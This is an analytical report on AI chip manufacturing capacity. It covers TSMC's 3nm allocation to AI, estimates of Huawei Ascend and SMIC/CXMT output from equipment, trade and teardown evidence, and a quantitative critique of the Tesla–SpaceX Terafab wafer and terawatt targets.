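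In 2025 Apple probably used more 3nm wafers than all four AI designers together. That changed in 2026 as most of the main accelerators moved from 5nm-class processes to 3nm, including NVIDIA's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, because they include server processors and networking chips as well as accelerators, and they leave out 5nm wafers, which Epoch AI counts. Even so, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) puts AI's share of TSMC's business much higher than Epoch AI's figures for the year before would suggest. The logic wafers and packaging that the four designers used in 2025 cost about $15.3 billion, or 13% of TSMC's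 revenue. Growth explains some of the difference, and a broader definition of "AI chips" probably explains some of the rest.

TSMC cannot quickly add 3nm capacity, because it has to build cleanrooms before it can install machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3nm lines above 100% of their stated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some layers to other fabs. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) reported early in the year that customers had booked all of TSMC's 3nm capacity through 2027.

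Analysts disagreed about which component was scarcest. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought that it was logic and that CoWoS was easing, partly because TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. In May, Epoch AI still described memory as the bottleneck and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. By September, 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity were all short, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Because every component was close to its limit, the scarcest one could change from one quarter to the next, and extra supply of any single component would raise output only slightly.

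Memory makers also had less reason to switch wafers to HBM. Prices for ordinary DRAM had risen so far that it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so, and Chiam and colleagues thought accelerator companies would have to pay more to persuade memory makers to switch.

In the same analysis, SemiAnalysis forecast that a quarter of smartphone makers' 3nm wafers could supply about 700,000 more Rubins. Those companies were due to start 437,000 wafers in 2026, so a quarter is about 109,000, or 6.4 Rubins per wafer. The earlier calculation for two large dies gave 21.3, and even a die yield of 50% would give 15.2, so yield probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Each Rubin is used alongside other chips made on 3nm wafers, such as NVIDIA's Vera processor and its network switches, and SemiAnalysis may have counted those too. If so, "wafers per accelerator" can differ by a factor of three depending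 on whether it means the processor dies or the whole system.

Epoch AI's component estimates end in 2025, so they do not cover this shortage. Its sales data is newer, last updated on 24 November 2026 according to *AI chips*, but sales lag wafer production when a new product arrives. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales when its quarter ended in July 2026, and Shilov reports that it took in $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems the next quarter. TSMC must have been making Rubin wafers for months by July, but an estimate based on sales alone would have counted none of them.

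### Why compute can grow faster than wafers

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. CoWoS capacity grew nearly as fast, by about 2.2 times a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but fab capacity has grown far more slowly. Epoch AI's own figures for 2024 and 2025 help to explain the difference:

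- The world's supply of 3nm and 5nm wafers rose from about 2.5 million to 3.8 million, or 1.53 times.
- The four designers' share of those wafers rose from 7.1% to 10%, or 1.41 times.

Multiplying these gives 2.16 times as many wafers for AI chips. For total computing power to grow 2.5 times, each wafer would also have to provide 16% more. This figure is rough, because the sales data covers more companies and chips reach customers weeks after TSMC finishes the wafers. The calculation still suggests that most of the growth came from additional wafers, many of which would otherwise have gone to other customers.

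Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of TPUs through Broadcom rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful. A newer process can fit more circuits on the same area of silicon, and designers can give more of that area to the arithmetic that AI models need.

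Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so a count of logic wafers would miss much of that improvement.

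AI companies can't keep taking wafers from other customers for long. If AI's share of TSMC's 3nm output rises from just under 60% to 86% in 2027, they will get about 45% more wafers from that change alone. After that, taking every remaining 3nm wafer would give them only 16% more. Further growth would have to come from new fabs, other processes such as 2nm, or more computing power per wafer.

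## Estimating capacity from outside: equipment, imports and Chinese AI chips

The Chinese company Huawei does not publish how many of its Ascend AI accelerators it makes, nor does SMIC, which makes processor dies for Huawei, publish how many wafers go into them. Researchers therefore have no reported sales to work back from, and have to estimate capacity from machine deliveries, spending, buildings, trade records and the parts inside finished chips.

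### Counting lithography machines

Only ASML makes EUV machines, so its deliveries limit how many of the most advanced chips the world can produce. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, calculated that limit on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. Patel started from the roughly 2 million EUV passes needed to make one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators. The 55,000 wafers at 3nm account for 1.1 million of these, at 20 passes each, and the 170,000 DRAM wafers for most of the rest. If a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, then

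75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt of AI chips a year. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of the machines, and ASML was making about 70 a year, a rate Patel expected to rise to about 100 by 2030. That would give the world about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

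The number of machines is fairly certain, but their speed and workload are assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumptions | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's | 3.4 | 207 |
| 195 wafers an hour, the rated speed of one recent model | 1.3 | 538 |
| 10 EUV passes per DRAM wafer, the top of ASML's range for 2030 | 4.9 | 143 |

Some evidence supports Patel's low speed figure. On paper, an EUV machine that exposes 174 wafers an hour with 80% uptime can do about 3,300 a day, so five machines could print five layers on 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, but SK Hynix ordered roughly 20. Chen infers in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* that the machines' real speed must be well below 100 wafers an hour, perhaps because the layers need a lot of light or the machines stop often.

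Multiplying the number of machines by their rated speed usually overestimates capacity, because some machines are not yet installed and others are not the bottleneck.

The method is harder to apply to China. Export controls keep EUV machines out, so SMIC makes its 7nm-class chips with older DUV machines, which can also print much simpler chips. A count of DUV machines therefore does not show how many are used for AI processors. Chinese companies also buy machines early when they expect new controls, so imports can overstate current capacity. They can also understate it, because SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked toolmaker, is copying foreign equipment, and its machines would not appear in foreign suppliers' deliveries.

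### Spending and satellite images

Another approach is to divide a company's equipment spending by the typical cost of equipping a fab for one wafer start a month. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on fab equipment in 2024, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis. At illustrative costs of $200 million and $400 million per 1,000 wafer starts a month, that money would buy capacity for 36,500 and 18,250 wafer starts a month, respectively. The true cost depends heavily on the process, which an outsider may not know.

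Spending also tends to overstate current capacity. Huawei buys some machines to take apart and copy, and these will never process product wafers. But spending records can omit purchases made through companies with hidden links to Huawei. Patel and colleagues mention the possible diversion of more than $30 billion of imported equipment. At $200 million per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, $30 billion would equip fabs for another 150,000 wafers a month.

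Satellite images show when construction begins and how large the buildings are, but not which machines are inside, so a researcher who assumes that a new fab is fully equipped could overestimate its capacity for years. A Financial Times report, summarised by Geopolitechs, described three Huawei fabs under construction that would together have more capacity than SMIC's comparable lines. Satellite images could confirm that the buildings exist, but not who controls them or which process node they use.

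Researchers can also look for the data centres where the chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats a count of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because the count includes only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

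### Customs records

Customs records show the value and type of goods that cross a border and the countries involved. Epoch AI used them to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. By its estimate, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

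何 also gives China's share of the number of chips, which is about 18%. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

China's 10% share includes chips it makes itself. Finished Ascend chips sold in China don't cross a border, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production to the customs records. China's share therefore depends partly on an estimate of Huawei's output, and any error in that estimate affects the share.

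Product codes in trade data also cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas. Chips can enter a country inside servers, which have a different code. The United States has roughly balanced chip trade with Taiwan, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), even though TSMC makes NVIDIA's processors there.

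Smuggled chips may be missing from trade records or mislabelled in them, but researchers can sometimes detect them by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap could be smuggled AI servers, assuming it does not come from ordinary differences in how the two countries classify and record goods.

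Such records usually lead to underestimates. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, says its findings "almost certainly understate" diversion because it counted only chips named explicitly in the available documents. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

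### Taking chips apart

A teardown can identify who made each part of a chip. TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. Huawei had obtained the TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo.

Someone who counted 910Cs and assumed that SMIC had made all the dies would therefore have overestimated SMIC's output. But a teardown covers only a few chips, and Huawei could have used SMIC dies in others. It is also weak evidence of current supply, because the parts may have been stored for a year or more. To estimate how many Ascends contain foreign parts, researchers need separate evidence of the stockpile's size.

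### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2025?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. US officials put the maximum at about 200,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported target of 400,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascends for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

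| | US officials | IEEE ComSoc | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends in 2025 | up to 200,000 | about 300,000 (910C only) | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| Ascends in 2026 | not given | 600,000 (910C only) | 250,000–300,000 using Chinese HBM | 1.5 million |
| SMIC's advanced wafers a month | not given | not given | 45,000 at the end of 2025, at most 20,000 needed for Ascends | not the limit |
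| Die yield | not given | not given | lower than TSMC's | not the limit |
| Stockpiled TSMC dies | not given | not given | over 2.9 million | used up during 2026 |
| HBM | not given | not given | 13 million foreign stacks, then about 2 million Chinese stacks in 2026 | over 10 million foreign stacks, then Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips in 2026 |

The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the older 910B has one. The dies-per-wafer formula used for Rubin gives about 80 of these dies per wafer. Yield is the least certain number. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only about one die in five is usable at Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC. If Huawei's yield were also 20%, each wafer would supply about 16 usable dies, enough for eight 910Cs.

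At that rate, 200,000 910Cs would need 25,000 wafers a year, or about 2,100 a month. This is less than 5% of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues give for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. SMIC's capacity alone would therefore not have held Huawei to 200,000 chips, unless SMIC gave it very few wafers or the yield was far below 20%. (The same analysis says that 20,000 wafers could produce "millions" of dies a month, but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if all of them work. It probably means millions a year.)

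The stockpile from TSMC probably explains much of the disagreement. If the 2025 chips other than 910Cs had one die each, the 805,000 Ascends used about 1.46 million dies. The 507,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2024 were mostly 910Bs, so they used at most about 760,000 dies. The total for the two years is about 2.2 million, and TSMC supplied more than 2.9 million. Huawei could therefore have made all these chips without SMIC, even if over 20% of the TSMC dies had failed in packaging. It did use some SMIC dies, but the total is almost no help in estimating how many. The US officials may have counted only chips with dies made in China, in which case their figure and the higher ones could both be about right.

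The figure of 200,000 now looks too low for all Ascends. The teardown supports the claim that Huawei was using TSMC dies, and a later estimate from Epoch AI is close to that of Patel and colleagues. But Epoch AI takes some of its other inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not fully independent. The Bloomberg report also implies less than half as many 910Cs as SemiAnalysis does.

Dies are also easy to confuse with chips. The same Bloomberg report gives a figure of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2026. The 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those, at two dies each, so the plan was for far fewer than 1.6 million accelerators.

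### Why the forecasts for 2026 diverged

The disagreement about 2026 was over memory. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could make enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs, but that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per 910C, that would be enough for 250,000, though their own range went up to 300,000. They assumed no smuggling.

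Epoch AI instead estimates 1.5 million Ascends, by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably a type called LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | remaining Korean HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

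The two analyses nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM could support. Almost all of the difference comes from the other three rows.

Even on SemiAnalysis' own numbers, it is plausible that some Korean HBM remained. If all 1.31 million Ascends from 2024 and 2025 had used eight stacks each, they would have taken 10.5 million of the 13 million stacks, leaving enough for about 300,000 more 910Cs. Many were 910Bs, which have less memory, so more stacks could have been left. But some stacks will have failed in packaging or gone to other Chinese designers.

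The largest source was slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered but dismissed as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a model processes the user's input, which depends less on memory speed, and was mass-producing the chip in the first quarter of 2026. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so it is not an equal replacement.

Evidence from 2026 favours the higher forecast. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, which matches Epoch AI's median. But the newspaper's figure and the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's model both come from reports of Huawei's plans, not counts of finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the computing power NVIDIA would ship.

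Year-end capacity can greatly overstate how much Chinese HBM goes into accelerators that year. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. If CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025 and increased that rate steadily through 2026, about 111,000 wafers would go into accelerators finished in 2026. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would give 360,000.

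### What China's wafer total reveals

Huawei designs Ascend AI chips, SMIC makes processor dies, CXMT makes memory, and other contractors stack and package the parts. These companies are separate, but they can shift work among themselves. If Huawei's own fabs open, for example, SMIC will have more capacity for Cambricon and other designers. Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi still buy chips from TSMC, which also leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI. A national total is useful because it does not change when Chinese companies reallocate wafers among themselves.

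An estimate of wafer capacity can give an upper limit on processor output. SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers a month would be enough for about 4.3 million 910Cs a year at a 20% yield, if SMIC made nothing else. This is more than five times the highest estimate of 2025 output, so the limit is too loose to predict production. Commercial databases would not help much, because their "advanced logic" category also includes 14nm and 16nm wafers, and the OECD thinks they probably undercount Chinese fabs.

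Total wafer capacity can also rise while AI chip output falls. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2026, to 60,000 wafers a month, but in the same analysis they expected Ascend output to fall by more than 60% for lack of memory. Their memory forecast was probably too pessimistic, but a more accurate count of SMIC's wafers would not have shown how much memory would limit output.

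A chip's design also affects how many chips each wafer supplies. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, much smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If yield falls exponentially with area and is 20% for the larger die, it would be about 38% for the smaller one at the same defect rate. Each wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, of which about 54 would work, enough for 27 chips compared with eight for the 910C.

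China's DRAM total is even less informative about AI chips. CXMT was expected to reach about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, with only 5,000, less than 2%, for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028. CXMT could get much of that increase by converting ordinary DRAM lines, so HBM output could grow many times faster than the country's DRAM capacity.

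## Terafab: one wafer figure for logic, memory and packaging

Tesla and SpaceX plan to put most of an AI chip supply chain on a single campus in Texas, and the usual figure for its capacity is one number of wafers. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, announced the project, called Terafab, in March 2026. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Elon Musk Says He's Building the Largest Semiconductor Fab Ever* (2026) gives the goals as 1 million wafer starts a month and 1 terawatt of computing power a year, for $25 billion. Production would begin at 100,000 wafers a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Factory to Rule Them All* (2026). (A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts. Here it means the electricity that one year's output of chips would draw when running.)

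*Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that Terafab's website describes logic, memory and advanced packaging in one factory. In its application for a Texas tax break, SpaceX instead listed chip design, photomasks, wafer fabrication, advanced packaging and the assembly of complete systems (reproduced in Texas Comptroller, *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property*, 2026). The application does not mention memory, although "wafer fabrication" could include it.

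### Targets, money and buildings

Musk first spoke of two factories in Austin, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). The plan now calls for a research fab at Tesla's Austin campus, where construction began in April 2026, and a much larger production site in Grimes County, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*.

Intel joined Terafab in April. That month, Musk said Intel's next-generation 14A process seemed the right choice, but it was unclear who would run the manufacturing, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). By October, it seemed that Intel would license 14A and Musk's team would build and run the fab, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026).

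Two published costs for the first phase differ by a factor of about three, probably because they cover different parts of the project. A county notice in May put the first phase at $55 billion or more and the full project at up to $119 billion, according to a CNBC story on SemiWiki. In August, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) gave "more than $16.8 billion" for the first phase. SpaceX divided the project into four phases, each spread over two school districts. TeraFab AI's *Project Description* and the state's list of tax agreements put phases 3 and 4 at about $65 billion. If all four phases come to $119 billion, the first two would come to $54 billion, which is close to the May figure, so that figure may cover phases 1 and 2 together.

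Only phase 1 is close to a commitment. SpaceX told the state that it would decide whether to build each later phase after finishing the one before. The Texas Comptroller projects construction of phase 2 from 2029 to 2031, and phase 4 would not begin until 2035. In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX described only a "general framework" with Tesla and said the two had not yet settled timelines, milestones or spending, according to Electrek (2026). Tom's Hardware reports from the same filing that Tesla and Intel have no obligation to stay in the project. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, found that Tesla had not used the word "Terafab" in any securities filing up to its first-quarter report.

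By late September, builders had already poured concrete foundations in Grimes County and were still clearing land (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*). In October, Musk said he was targeting volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", and a first test chip from the Austin fab in May or June 2027 (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries.

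| Figure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 million starts a month, 1 terawatt a year | long-term goals |
| 100,000 starts a month | first production target |
| 3,000 wafers a month in 2029 | trial run, in an earlier press report |
| Phases 2 to 4, bringing the total to $119 billion | optional |
| Phase 1, $16.8 billion | tax agreements, a $30 million state grant and foundations |
| Production capacity in Grimes County | zero |

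Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist* reports the trial run, which is one three-hundredth the size of the long-term goal. A database that entered "Terafab, 1 million" for the end of the decade could therefore be wrong by a very large factor.

### Two readings of 100,000 wafer starts

SpaceX and Tesla have not published how the wafers would divide between logic and memory. Neither the project description nor the property list that SpaceX gave Texas contains a wafer figure. The closest thing to a split is analyst Ben Bajarin's ratio for AI systems, which is not a plan for this site. Gentic.news gives it as about 50,000 logic wafers and 140,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt of computing power. The article probably mislabels these as wafers per month, since Kandek's similar estimate of 231,000 wafers is the total needed to build one gigawatt.

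The split matters a great deal. If Terafab made an accelerator like Rubin, with two large processor dies and 96 DRAM dies, each logic wafer would supply processors for 22.4 accelerators and each DRAM wafer would supply memory for about 3.5, on the assumptions used for packaging and memory. Each logic wafer would therefore need 6.3 DRAM wafers. The table applies this ratio to 100,000 starts. Both the split and the accelerator design are assumptions.

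| Per month | All starts are logic | Logic and DRAM, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Logic starts | 100,000 | 13,700 |
| DRAM starts | 0 | 86,300 |
| Accelerators | 2.24 million | 306,000 |
| DRAM wafers needed from other companies | 632,000 | 0 |
| Packaging wafers needed | 190,000 | 26,000 |

If every wafer start is logic, the site could supply processors for about 27 million accelerators a year, slightly more than DIGITIMES expects the world to ship in 2027. It would also need outside memory and as much packaging capacity as suppliers expect TSMC to have at the end of 2027. The matched site makes about a seventh as many accelerators but needs no outside DRAM. If the 100,000 figure also includes packaging wafers, the output would fall to about 243,000.

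If the yield of processor dies fell from 70% to 50%, the all-logic site would lose 29% of its output. The matched site would lose only about 5% if its owner could move capacity from memory to logic, because most of its wafers are memory. In practice, the owner would have to buy new machines to do that.

Terafab's actual products will differ from Rubin. The companies plan one kind of processor for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and a high-power kind for data centres in space, according to *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* in Tom's Hardware. If the robot chip used much less memory than Rubin, a matched site would need far more logic and less DRAM than the table shows.

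Outsiders might hope to infer the split from machine orders. With 20 EUV passes for a logic wafer, five for a DRAM wafer and Patel's figure of 591,000 passes per machine a year, the all-logic site needs 41 EUV machines and the matched site 14. 24/7 Wall St. gives about 20 for a leading-edge fab of this size. Unfortunately that number fits neither case well, and if the machines ran at their rated speed of 195 wafers an hour, the all-logic site would need only 16. An order for 20 machines would therefore not settle the question without better evidence on their speed. (The layer counts for 14A will also differ from these.)

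### Is a million starts 70% of TSMC?

Rallies' *TSMC to Produce Chips for $25B Tesla-SpaceX Terafab* puts Terafab's 1 million wafer starts a month at nearly 70% of TSMC's current capacity, which is about right. TSMC's reported capacity for 2025 works out to just over 1.4 million 300mm wafers a month, so the share is 71% if Terafab also uses 300mm wafers. Terafab's starts would then equal 80% of the wafers TSMC shipped.

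The two totals cover different things. TSMC's includes wafers from processes more than 20 years old but no commodity memory, while Terafab's would exclude old processes but might include a great deal of memory. If Terafab's million wafer starts divide in the same proportions as the matched site's, only about 137,000 would be logic.

| Measure of TSMC | Wafers a month | If all 1 million starts are logic | If 137,000 are logic |
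|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity, 2025 | 1,417,000 | 71% | 10% |
| 3nm and 5nm wafers, 2025 | 283,000 | 353% | 48% |
| 2nm capacity, end of 2026 | about 90,000 | 1,111% | 152% |

The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 million wafers for the year. The third comes from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, which combines press reports of early 3nm capacity with TSMC's statement that 2nm capacity would start 45% higher. The third row is the closest comparison because Terafab plans to use processes below 2nm. Depending on the split, Terafab would have either 11 times or 1.5 times TSMC's 2nm capacity, and the 70% figure in the headlines is a poor guide to either ratio.

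In the matched case, the other 863,000 wafer starts would be for DRAM, nearly three times the capacity that CXMT was expected to reach by the end of 2025. Comparing Terafab with memory makers would therefore be at least as informative as comparing it with TSMC.

Terafab's million-wafer figure also has no date, whereas TSMC expects its capacity for 2nm and the process after it to grow by 70% a year until 2028. If that growth started from 90,000 wafers a month, TSMC would reach about 260,000 by 2028, and 137,000 would be about half of that.

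The two companies' capacity could also overlap. HardverFokusz.hu reports talks in which TSMC would help to build and maintain the site and rent some of its capacity in return. Cherney reports that Musk later said Terafab would run the facility itself. If a deal did go ahead, both companies could count the rented wafers, TSMC in its own total and Terafab in its million.

### What a terawatt a year would take

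Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* works backwards from the terawatt, starting with wafer estimates from the research firm Bernstein. Bernstein divided the terawatt by the power of an NVIDIA server rack, between 120 and 600 kilowatts, to get the number of racks, then converted racks into wafers using assumptions about die sizes, memory and yields. It estimated 22.4 million wafers a year for Rubin Ultra GPUs, 2.7 million for their accompanying CPUs and 15.8 million for HBM.

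| | Logic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 25.1 million | 15.8 million |
| Assumed size of one fab, in starts a month | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Fabs needed with no losses | 105 | 9 |
| Fabs needed after an allowance for yield | 126 | at least 12 |
| Cost of each fab | $30 billion | at least $20 billion |
| Total cost | $3.78 trillion | $240 billion |

Tom's Hardware adds hundreds of billions of dollars for packaging plants, for a total "well north of $4 trillion". It also assumes 100 lithography machines for each logic fab, or 12,600 in all. ASML shipped 179 machines of the relevant kinds in 2025, and at that rate 12,600 would take about 70 years. Bernstein's own range is 142 to 358 fabs and $5 trillion to $13 trillion, because it assumes that every fab costs $35 billion and can start 50,000 wafers a month.

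Bernstein had already allowed for yield, so Tom's Hardware may be counting some losses twice. At an 80% yield, the number of logic fabs required should also be 131, not 126. The 40.9 million wafers a year would fill only 68 fabs of the size Bernstein assumed, less than half of its lowest count. Bernstein may have included other chips or spare capacity in that count.

The memory figure looks much too low. At about 45 working dies each, the GPU wafers would supply 1 billion processor dies. The memory wafers, at 520 dies each, would supply at most about 8.2 billion DRAM dies. That is about eight per processor die, whereas Rubin has 48. Kandek's estimate of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt implies 170 million a year for a terawatt, more than ten times Bernstein's figure, though it may include ordinary server memory as well as HBM. At the costs in the table, those wafers would require about 94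 memory fabs costing $1.9 trillion, bringing the total to around $6 trillion.

None of this rescues the terawatt goal. Even $4 trillion is more than 30 times the $119 billion that SpaceX has described to Texas.

### Do the announced figures fit together?

A million wafer starts a month is 12 million a year. The table shows how much computing power those wafers would supply under each estimate of the wafers needed per gigawatt.

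| Estimate | Wafers per gigawatt | Gigawatts from 12 million wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, logic only | 25,000 | 478 |
| Bernstein, logic and HBM | 41,000 | 293 |
| Kandek, logic only | 61,000 | 197 |
| Kandek, logic and DRAM | 231,000 | 52 |

The goal is 1,000 gigawatts. A million wafer starts would provide less than half of that, even if every wafer were logic and other companies supplied all the memory. If Terafab made its own memory and Kandek's ratio held, they would provide about a twentieth. The first target of 100,000 starts would supply between 5 and 48 gigawatts a year, which would still be a large amount for two companies.

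Musk has also said that his companies need 100 to 200 billion AI processors a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Twelve million wafers would have to hold 8,300 to 16,700 chips each, so each chip could occupy at most 8.5 square millimetres, about 1% of the area of a Rubin die. Dividing a terawatt among that many chips gives each one 5 to 10 watts. The chip count therefore can't refer to the high-power processors that SpaceX wants for space, though it may refer to a future with many small, low-power ones.

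A design that uses more power per wafer could narrow the gap between the wafer and terawatt goals. But a weakness of measuring a fab in watts is that more efficient chips lower its stated capacity. If engineers halved the electricity needed for the same calculations, the same number of chips would count as half a terawatt instead of one, even though they did as much work.

Spending is another check on the wafer figure. At the costs Tom's Hardware assumes, capacity for 1,000 monthly wafer starts costs $1.5 billion for logic and about $133 million for DRAM. A site with 100,000 logic starts would cost $150 billion, more than all four phases combined, while the matched site would cost about $32 billion before packaging. Phase 1's $16.8 billion would buy around 11,000 logic starts or 53,000 starts in the matched proportions.

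Both figures are probably too high, because the money also has to pay for the gas turbines, large batteries, GPUs and space computing test facility that TeraFab AI's *Description of Eligible Property* lists alongside the chipmaking machines. The document also shows that SpaceX expects to spend $10.4 billion on phase 1 in one of the two school districts, including $6.5 billion in 2028. Machines that arrive in the second half of that year could add little to output before 2029, so the schedule is hard to reconcile with full production in the third quarter.

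### Why put everything on one site?

In its Texas application, SpaceX mainly argues that a single campus would shorten production and let engineers revise designs faster. If a chip failed a test, the designers could order a new photomask from a nearby building and run another batch of wafers without waiting for a place in a foundry's schedule.

That could be an advantage, but wafer starts per month would not measure it. With the same starts, a shorter cycle time means fewer unfinished wafers in the fab but no lasting change in monthly output. Trying out more designs could reduce product output, since trial wafers use starts that would otherwise go to products. The time from a finished design to a tested package would better measure what integration had achieved.

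A single owner can also expand all the stages together, whereas separate companies each take a risk if they expand before the others. Terafab could order machines for all three lines to arrive in the same quarter. To check whether the lines had expanded together, an analyst would need each line's capacity on the same date, expressed as the number of accelerators it could support.

The strength of specialists is experience. Tom's Hardware estimates that a new leading-edge process takes more than five years to develop, much of it spent fitting hundreds of steps together in a development fab, and that money can't easily speed this up. A licence for 14A, a logic process, would spare Terafab part of this work, but it would not help much with DRAM or with stacking memory, and Terafab's staff would still have to learn to run it at a good yield. TrendForce reports that Samsung suggested giving Tesla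 more capacity at its fab in Taylor, Texas, instead. Because specialists have more experience, capacity estimates should not assume the same yield for Terafab's wafer starts as for TSMC's. At a processor yield of 35%, the matched site would make 153,000 accelerators a month instead of 306,000.

Integration also leaves less room for mistakes in balancing the lines. If the matched site's logic and packaging lines work as planned but its memory line produces half as many usable dies, the site can finish only 153,000 accelerators, and half of its logic and packaging capacity is idle. A design change can have a similar effect. If the next accelerator used 16 DRAM dies per stack instead of 12, the same memory line could support a quarter fewer accelerators.

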